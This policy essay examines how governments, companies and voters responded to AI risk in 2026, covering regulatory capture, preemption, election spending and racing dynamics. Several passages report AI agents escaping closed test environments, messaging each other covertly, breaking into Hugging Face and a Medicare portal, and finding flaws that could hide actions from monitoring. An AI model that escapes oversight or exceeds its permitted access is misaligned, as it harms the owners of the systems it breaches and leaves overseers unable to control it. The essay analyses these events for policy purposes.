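On 18 November the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in the country's AI safeguards. It notes that the government has no statutory right to examine a model, no power to stop a dangerous one and no mandatory system for reporting incidents.

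### A declaration at the United Nations

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call at the UN for control of frontier AI. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia and the president of the European Commission. They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents and consider a new UN institution that could set standards and verify compliance.

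The leaders' joint statement calls for binding measures but is not itself binding. It creates no agency and doesn't specify which capabilities should trigger action. The United States and China didn't sign it, and Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* reports that Britain, France, Japan and India didn't either. Companies build nearly all of the most capable models in countries that didn't sign.

The organisers have in mind something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Skupina 22 zemí přijala v OSN deklaraci o regulaci umělé inteligence*. President Eisenhower proposed that agency in December 1953, and it began work in 1957 with both superpowers as members. An AI agency would probably take longer to set up without the superpowers. The day after the launch, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to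 control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

### The summer of 2026 as a test

AI agents entered outside computer systems in 2026 while companies were testing or training them. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately but found a way to exchange some 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

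Anthropic then found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a testing partner had accidentally given the models real internet access, and they got in by fairly simple means, such as guessing weak passwords. OpenAI's agents also gained access to an Australian Medicare portal.

These incidents test Barnett's argument well because they gave governments the kind of warning he expected. The danger was visible, experts could explain it, and the damage was limited. The UN's scientific panel on AI concluded that safeguards were failing to keep up with capabilities, though it didn't predict a severe loss of control. The table counts each government's response starting from the Hugging Face attack in mid-July.

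| Who responded | What they did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Sent general requests for information (late August) | 6 weeks |
| 22 leaders at the UN | Signed a declaration (21 September) | 10 weeks |
| White House | Announced a task force (4 October) | 12 weeks |
| British government | Promised new protections (12 October) | 13 weeks |
| European Commission | Sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents (6 November) | 17 weeks |
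| Members of Congress | Published two new bills (early December) | 20 weeks |

The Commission would probably have sent some requests in August even without the incidents, because its powers had just taken effect. The US Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. It will probably require executives to testify and hand over documents, according to the law firm Baker Botts' briefing *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

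The European Commission has gone furthest toward enforcement. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, says that companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also says that companies don't always know what their own agents are doing. This seriously limits every law that relies on incident reports, since a company can't report something it hasn't noticed.

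OpenAI and Anthropic replied by 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, says the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies, and the Commission has fined neither company.

The Act is Europe's strictest AI law, but it may not cover the incidents, which are the clearest warning so far. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about this. The Act exempts some research and development done before a product goes on sale, and the agents were being tested, so the exemption might apply. But developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce risks that arise during development.

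Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replies in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new powers, timetable or obligations on developers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) explains that around the same time the government formally proposed adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If Parliament passes the clause in that form, it will address much of Polo's criticism.

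The White House has relied on requests. In June, before the incidents, Trump had already signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine new models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treats this as a sharp change of policy. The change supports Barnett, because the administration had rejected AI safety rules and changed course after seeing what new models could do to computer security. But as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out, the order gave officials no authority to block a release.

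The new task force told companies in October to report incidents, and it has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies that signed a voluntary White House accord have also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. These measures might change what companies do, but they are still only a first step toward binding rules because no one can enforce them.

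Congress has moved from general statements to detailed bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and is the least prescriptive.
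- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, and it would let officials limit how quickly a company's models improve.

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would apply to models that companies use only internally, so lawmakers seem to have learned something from the summer. But most of its measures would begin 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would start in December 2028, almost two and a half years after the attack on Hugging Face.

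### What voters want

Americans wanted AI rules well before the incidents. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults favoured rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. The Pew Research Center found that 58% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

Politicians can't tell from support for a policy whether it will affect how people vote. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone said AI, and far more people named the government, the economy or immigration. That seems to have changed by the November 2026 midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

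The result is striking, but it doesn't show that AI mattered more to voters than prices or health care, because the question combined AI with data centres and voters could say that several issues weighed heavily. WilmerHale says candidates campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A politician could satisfy many of these voters without acting on catastrophic risk.

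Still, these concerns may keep public attention on AI from fading the way Downs's theory would predict. Most people notice their electricity bill but will never notice an agent escaping from a test. Democrats won both houses of Congress and have promised hearings on AI companies. More than two dozen House members have also joined a cross-party caucus on AI safety. But some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special committee on AI because they want to keep the subject for their own committees.

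### The 2023 prediction against the record

The table shows how far each measure had got by early December 2026.

| Measure | When its duties begin | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|
| Summit and UN declarations | No binding duties | Declaration |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Law, with enforcement starting |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | December 2027 and August 2028 | Law, but postponed |
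| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Law in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Law, not yet in force |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Law, audits not yet required |
| China's generative AI rules | August 2023 | Changed conduct, mainly on content |
| British powers over frontier developers | No date | Proposal |

Barnett was right that governments would regulate AI, and they did so fairly quickly. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs, while California enacted a binding law on catastrophic AI risk less than two years after the Bletchley summit.

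Barnett was also mostly right that the rules would get stricter. Trump's repeal of Biden's order and the European delays were steps toward looser rules, but the newer state laws require more than the older ones, and the bills in Congress would require much more. So far, people who expected governments to ignore AI until a disaster have predicted less accurately than Barnett.

His broader conclusion, that AI would receive roughly the attention and diligence it deserves, has much less support. Outside China, no authority has yet punished a frontier developer under any of these laws, and there is little evidence that the laws have made companies test more or release later. Some companies paused work after the incidents, but they did so voluntarily. The record therefore supports the claim that society is "on track" in the sense of moving in the right direction, but leaves in doubt whether it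 is moving fast enough.

Five months is a short time in which to judge the response to the summer's incidents, and the new Congress doesn't meet until January. Barnett's forecast about American tests for AI deception runs until 2035, and the SAFE AI Act would let officials set such tests.

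## Is the AI industry shaping the rules in its own favour?

Most laws on frontier AI are still light, possibly because the companies they cover have kept them that way. The reason matters to whether society is on a good trajectory. If the rules are weak because legislators are still learning about AI, they will probably improve with experience, but if AI companies have steered legislators away from stronger rules, the rules may stay weak as those companies get richer.

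### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Established firms might, for example, welcome a licensing rule that keeps newcomers out. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now closely associate the idea with him.

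Stigler thought researchers could identify a rule's real purpose by looking at who gained from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this makes regulatory capture far too easy to find, since almost every rule benefits somebody. Their example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to fight the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter thought they could.

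Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as the repeated or consistent steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward the interest of the regulated industry, by that industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should show three things:

1. What the public interest required, stated clearly enough that critics could show it to be wrong.
2. That policy moved away from the public interest and toward what the industry wanted.
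3. That the industry intended this shift, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Hardly any case meets the definition of regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss think the agency that once controlled entry to the US airline industry comes closest, but even in that case they call part of the proof elusive. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* describes the definition as exceptionally demanding for this reason. A company can therefore greatly influence a law without anyone being able to prove capture.

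Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a safety law would be worth $10 billion a year to the public, and lobbying reduces that to $4 billion. This is weak capture, because the public is still better off with the law than without it. If lobbying made the law do more harm than good, it would be strong capture. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suggest that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all of them, are weakly captured, but that strong capture is much rarer.

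### Closed markets and weak rules

Many people who accuse AI companies of capture have Stigler's version in mind. They suspect that the largest companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. If every developer had to pay $2 million a year for an audit, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.01% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $10 million would spend 20%.

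A rule can shut out rivals and still be good for the public. Conversable Economist's *peltzman on stigler on regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's example of drug approval. Large firms can afford the high cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective more easily than small ones can, but patients do need safe drugs.

The American frontier laws don't fit this sort of capture very well, because their heavier duties mostly apply to the largest developers. The start-up in the example would pay nothing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules against competitors in recent decades, but adds that they have often turned existing rules to their advantage.

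Companies can also benefit when rules are weakened, removed or left unenforced, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They think most recent worries about capture, such as those in banking and oil drilling, are about this kind. It is also the more serious possibility with AI, since a company that escapes a testing requirement saves money whether or not it has small rivals.

### What policy experts saw in 2024

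*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most detailed study of how AI companies influence American policy. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with experts, including a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks, and asked which channels of influence mattered most in AI policy. The table shows the six that came up most often.

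| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Claiming that rules would cost the US an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs that also need the companies' computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to famous executives |
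| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Companies can set the agenda for regulation by narrowing the options before anyone votes. Some experts worried that AI companies were doing this by publishing their own safety policies. California's SB 53 later made publishing them a legal duty. This fits the experts' worry, but legislators may also have copied the companies because nobody else had a better model.

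The experts were mostly concerned about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Many worried about the influence of the AI industry, but most didn't think the industry had captured American policy.

The study is useful evidence of how the industry tries to influence policy, but poor evidence of how well it succeeds. The sample was small and not random, and nobody in it worked at a company that develops general-purpose models. The study counted how many experts mentioned each channel of influence, which could be quite different from how much that channel changed policy. The interviews also took place before any American state had passed a frontier safety law.

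The study's lobbying figures are older still. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. In 2023, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered were with industry. These figures show that companies have much better access than their critics, but not what the companies gained from it.

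The newer *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) takes a harsher view and calls the industry's influence a threat to the rule of law. The researchers looked for signs of capture in news articles about large AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they identified 27 patterns, similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. They counted 249 instances, often accompanied by the argument that regulation stifles innovation. This is good evidence that companies try to influence policy, which is part of Carpenter and Moss's third requirement. But a count of tactics doesn't show that any law moved away from the public interest. Some of the instances also involved companies breaking or disputing existing laws, such as copyright, which is a different problem from shaping new ones.

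### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
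2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

These are sensible precautions, and the first responds directly to the summer's incidents. But the accord is voluntary, with no penalties for companies that ignore it and no requirement to publish the audits. Several executives who attended the meeting, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times. Business Standard reports no government-appointed auditor and no standard method of testing, so two companies could pass very different audits.

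Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority will receive the reports. He writes that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Under the accord, a company's board could know about such an incident for weeks without the hacked government knowing.

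On the same day, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. It also gives his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. Görgen notes that the order doesn't mention risk and, for now, defines the new term exactly as the law defines the old one. The order therefore changes no company's duties, although a new definition could affect which systems later laws cover.

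To judge whether the accord is a case of capture, we need a view of what the public interest requires. A modest view is that someone other than the developer should check whether a powerful model is dangerous and be able to act on the findings. People who think even light rules would slow innovation too much may disagree. But preventing harm was the goal that the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews.

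The accord provides the check but not the power to act. Still, it probably moved policy slightly toward the public interest, because there was no binding federal rule for it to weaken. The companies also may not be the reason it has no penalties, since Trump already opposed new AI rules and thought the industry should police itself. Görgen himself reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had taken ideas for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader the day before.

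The accord therefore doesn't meet the standard for capture, though that could change if companies use it as a reason to reject binding rules. The text states that it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which might decide how companies report incidents. If legislators adopt its standards without much scrutiny, the companies will have written their own rules.

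### Preemption

The binding American rules on AI come from the states, so a company that wants weaker rules could try to have Congress override them. Carpenter and Moss describe such preemption as a favourite tool of deregulation under President George W. Bush. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for instance, federal banking agencies stopped states from applying their own mortgage laws to national banks.

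There are also respectable reasons to want preemption. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), a scholar at the Cato Institute worries that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation and make the country less competitive. Small companies would presumably also find it harder than large ones to follow dozens of different laws. The key question is whether federal law would let states set stricter rules or prevent them from doing so.

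The first big attempt to preempt state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium that would have put almost no federal rules in their place. The Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Had it survived, states would have had much less power to respond to the incidents of 2026, or to any other problems with AI before 2035. A later attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

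In December 2025, Trump tried another way to preempt state AI laws, ordering the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the technology industry welcomed the order, that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the policy, and that the policy had stalled by June. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* describes a plan to attach preemption to a package of bills on children's online safety.

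These attempts come closer to capture than the accord does. They would have removed protections without comparable replacements, and major technology companies have lobbied Congress for preemption. The executive order is especially worrying because it pursued a goal that the Senate had just rejected by 99 to 1. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is more likely to count as capture when officials do it without the approval of elected legislators. But an industry that had captured Congress would hardly have lost that vote so heavily, and the states kept passing laws. Companies plausibly attempted corrosive capture here, but so far they have mostly failed.

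The House draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published in June 2026 is harder to judge. For three years, it would stop states from regulating how companies build AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. In return, large developers would need an audit every six months from a licensed auditor with full access to their records, staff and systems. Developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a company that ignored one duty for a year might owe $365 million, far more than under California's law.

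The draft was stricter on audits and fines than any of the state laws it would have replaced. But it would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and its audit requirement would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Unions and consumer groups quickly rejected the draft, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. This looks more like a political bargain than capture, because the companies would have accepted substantial new duties in exchange for what they wanted.

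After the midterms, the bargain moved further from what the industry had asked for. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, her later bill with Obernolte, to set a minimum standard that overrides only less strict state laws. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

### When companies support a law

A company may support regulation because its leaders believe in it, because it wants public approval, or because it already does what the law would require. Suppose one company spends $50 million a year on safety testing and its rival spends nothing. A law requiring this testing would cost the rival $50 million a year and the first company nothing extra. The first company would gain an advantage, but the public might also benefit because the rival would have to test its models.

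We can therefore learn little from a company's support for a law alone, and more from the specific provisions it asks for. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that favour AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If a company endorses a testing law but quietly asks for an exemption that covers its own models, the request is more informative than the endorsement.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each backed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits from people injured by those models. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors for misconduct.

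The protection from lawsuits in SB 813 deserves suspicion because, if developers can choose and pay their certifiers, the certifiers have a reason to be lenient, and a lenient certificate would make it harder for victims to win in court. Several of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study were already concerned that private auditors might depend too much on the industry. But a company that only wanted easy certificates would have little reason to support AB 1405, which makes bad auditors easier to catch. The companies' support for the two bills doesn't show capture. Lobbying to keep the legal protection while weakening the checks on certifiers would be a much stronger sign of it.

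### Laws that became weaker

The best candidate for regulatory capture may be the weakening of state AI bills before governors signed them. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed the much lighter SB 53. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the final version allows only $1 million.

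On the modest view of the public interest above, policy in both states moved in the industry's direction. Companies had clearly tried to move it, but it is less clear how much of the change they caused. Some academics and members of Congress also opposed SB 1047, and Newsom objected that it regulated models by size, regardless of how risky their use was. Weak capture is therefore plausible but not proven. Any capture would have to be weak, because people in both states are probably still safer with these laws than with none.

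### Money in the midterms

AI money also went into the November 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts to help or oppose candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wanted light federal rules, while another, Public First, wanted stricter oversight. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

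| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's success rate looks better mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. A group that supports 40 near-certain winners and eight long shots can lose all eight and still claim that 83% of its candidates won. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing WIRED, reports that most of its candidates in competitive races lost. The losers included Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points.

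Donating to a candidate who is likely to win anyway may still buy access later, and spending against one candidate can frighten others. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress. He lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. A legislator who watched that race might decide not to write an AI bill, and nobody would see the influence. But the lesson for legislators is mixed, because the legislators who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

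The industry's spending also seems to have become a liability. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports The Intercept's finding that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Bores told Politico that an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*), though he had an obvious reason to say so. Democrats did well for many other reasons, so the defeat of Republicans whom the industry supported doesn't show that voters were punishing them for AI.

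The spending hasn't yet produced a law or blocked one in Congress, so it doesn't amount to capture. The industry is also divided. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) found that about half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action came from Anthropic, while OpenAI's president helped fund the opposing network. This division makes it harder for AI companies to dictate policy together. Their spending could still narrow the debate, because both networks are enthusiastic about AI and neither is likely to help a candidate who wants to stop its development altogether.

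### Resistance from regulators, and from other industries

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies is evidence against the idea that they control the federal government. The accord's voluntary promises might also have some force, because a company that advertises the promised safeguards but never builds them could be accused of deceiving the public. But agencies sometimes close investigations without taking action, and this one hasn't yet led to a penalty.

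Groups other than AI companies might also want to shape the rules in their favour. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure from schools, doctors, lawyers, media companies and other groups whose income AI threatens. Carpenter and Moss agree that interests other than the regulated industry can capture a regulator. An agency could resist pressure from OpenAI and still let doctors keep a cheap and accurate diagnostic system out of hospitals. The public would then lose some of the abundance that optimists expect.

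## Are companies and states racing, and can they slow down?

Weak rules would matter less if AI companies and governments could slow down voluntarily when going faster became too dangerous. Many critics of the trajectory claim doubt that they can, because they think both are in a race where each competitor accepts more risk than it would like for fear that rivals will get ahead.

Competition doesn't have to make companies less careful, and among airlines it has rewarded safety. An AI company is racing if it would test a model for longer, say three more months, if it knew its rivals would be just as careful. A company whose chief executive would release an untested model even with no rivals is reckless, but it isn't racing.

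Nobody can directly observe whether companies and states are racing or whether they can slow down. The best evidence comes from cases where they explain a risky choice by pointing to a rival, or slow down when their rivals don't.

### A model of a race

The best-known model of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and four quantities determine how dangerous the race is:

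- *n* is the number of teams.
- *s* is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- *µ* is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and *µ*, and the team with the highest score, skill minus safety, finishes first.
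- *e* is how hostile the teams are to each other, from 0 to 1. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. At a hostility of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/*µ*. Each race it wins instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/*µ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

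*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

The paper's graphs compare two teams with five, at hostilities of 1 and 0.5. If *µ* is 1, two teams with a hostility of 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Both would be better off if both took every precaution, because each would still win half the time and the winner's AI would always work. But neither will do so alone, because a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 from complete safety gains 0.01 from winning more often and loses only 0.005 from the added danger.

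The table gives the chance of disaster in each case when *µ* is 1, and shows how it depends on what the teams know.

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams makes the race safer, and in this table more teams make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by cutting corners on safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead.

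For example, suppose everyone knows that the leader is 0.2 ahead, and hostility is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team would rather choose a level just under 0.3 and win than lose. The leader is secure only at 0.2, where the second team would have to give up all its precautions to win. At a hostility of 0.5, the leader could choose 0.4 and still be secure. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the hostility, up to a maximum of 1.

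Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams build trust, share technology or merge. Merging would also concentrate power, which worries people who fear AI-enabled coups, and it doesn't always reduce the danger in the model. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level, having more teams makes the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

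### Where the model fits AI badly

In the model, the race ends as soon as one competitor wins. Real AI companies release one system after another, and a company in second place can still earn billions of dollars. Companies therefore have less reason to fear losing than in the model, unless one company's AI starts improving itself so quickly that nobody can catch up.

In the model, safety only slows a team down. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that teams need some safety to build a system that works in the real world. A company has commercial reasons to stop its agent from deleting customers' files, for example, but much weaker reasons to prevent a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

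The teams in the model also choose their level of safety once, with no regulator and no second chance. Real AI companies have had smaller failures to learn from, including the agent break-ins of 2026, and legislators have responded to some of them. Skill in the model is set by chance, whereas real companies can buy more computing power.

The model is therefore useful mainly for showing why competitors who all want to avoid a disaster might still make one likely, and what would make them more careful. Nobody should treat the 50% or the 80% as a forecast.

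### Spending and a broken pledge

The largest technology companies are spending heavily on AI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) put the four companies' planned capital spending at 77% above the previous year's, with much of it going to data centres.

AI companies' spending is weaker evidence of a race than it looks. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that companies are after a large share of the world's economic output, which is about $100 trillion a year. If everything they bought in 2026 wore out in five years, they would need $145 billion a year to recover the cost, or about 0.15% of that output. A company might spend this much simply because it expects plenty of customers. The spending does make a long pause harder, though, because a company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres can't easily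 leave them idle.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy change is better evidence. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

A company that would stop if it were far ahead, but not if rivals were close, is accepting more risk because of its rivals. It behaves like the leader in the model, whose safety depends on the size of its lead. The change may still be reasonable, because the public would gain little if Anthropic stopped alone and less careful companies soon built the same systems.

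### The pauses of 2026

Both leading developers paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, so the race is not strong enough to prevent every pause. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

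OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape their closed environments. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network and resumed training on 1 October.

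Both of OpenAI's training pauses have ended. They seem to have made its systems safer, but they were too short to show whether a company would give up its lead. If AI's abilities double every four months, a rival that keeps working gains only about 6% during an 11-day pause but would gain 68% during a three-month pause. A company willing to pause for 11 days may well refuse to pause for three months.

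Cancelling a release can cost a company more. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits its users had set. This is good evidence that safety problems can still stop a product. It also fits the commenter's objection to the model. Few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI could protect both its reputation and the public.

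The industry as a whole didn't slow down noticeably. By Amar Ujala's count, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released about two major models a week in the six weeks after 7 October, compared with an average of about one a week for the year. The count doesn't measure how carefully companies tested the models, but a sharp slowdown seems unlikely when releases had roughly doubled.

### Slowing down together

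In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a way out of the race in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He suggested that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

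The proposal is evidence of a race as well as a possible remedy, because it suggests that companies are moving faster than their leaders think best. But the leaders could also have selfish reasons for wanting rivals to slow down with them. A company in the lead would keep its position if everyone slowed down, and one falling behind would gain time.

Outside evaluators are the easiest step, because a company can accept them without waiting for anyone else. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes an early trial. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness in the safeguards on its products. The reviewers hadn't verified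 this, and they had no power to make the company wait.

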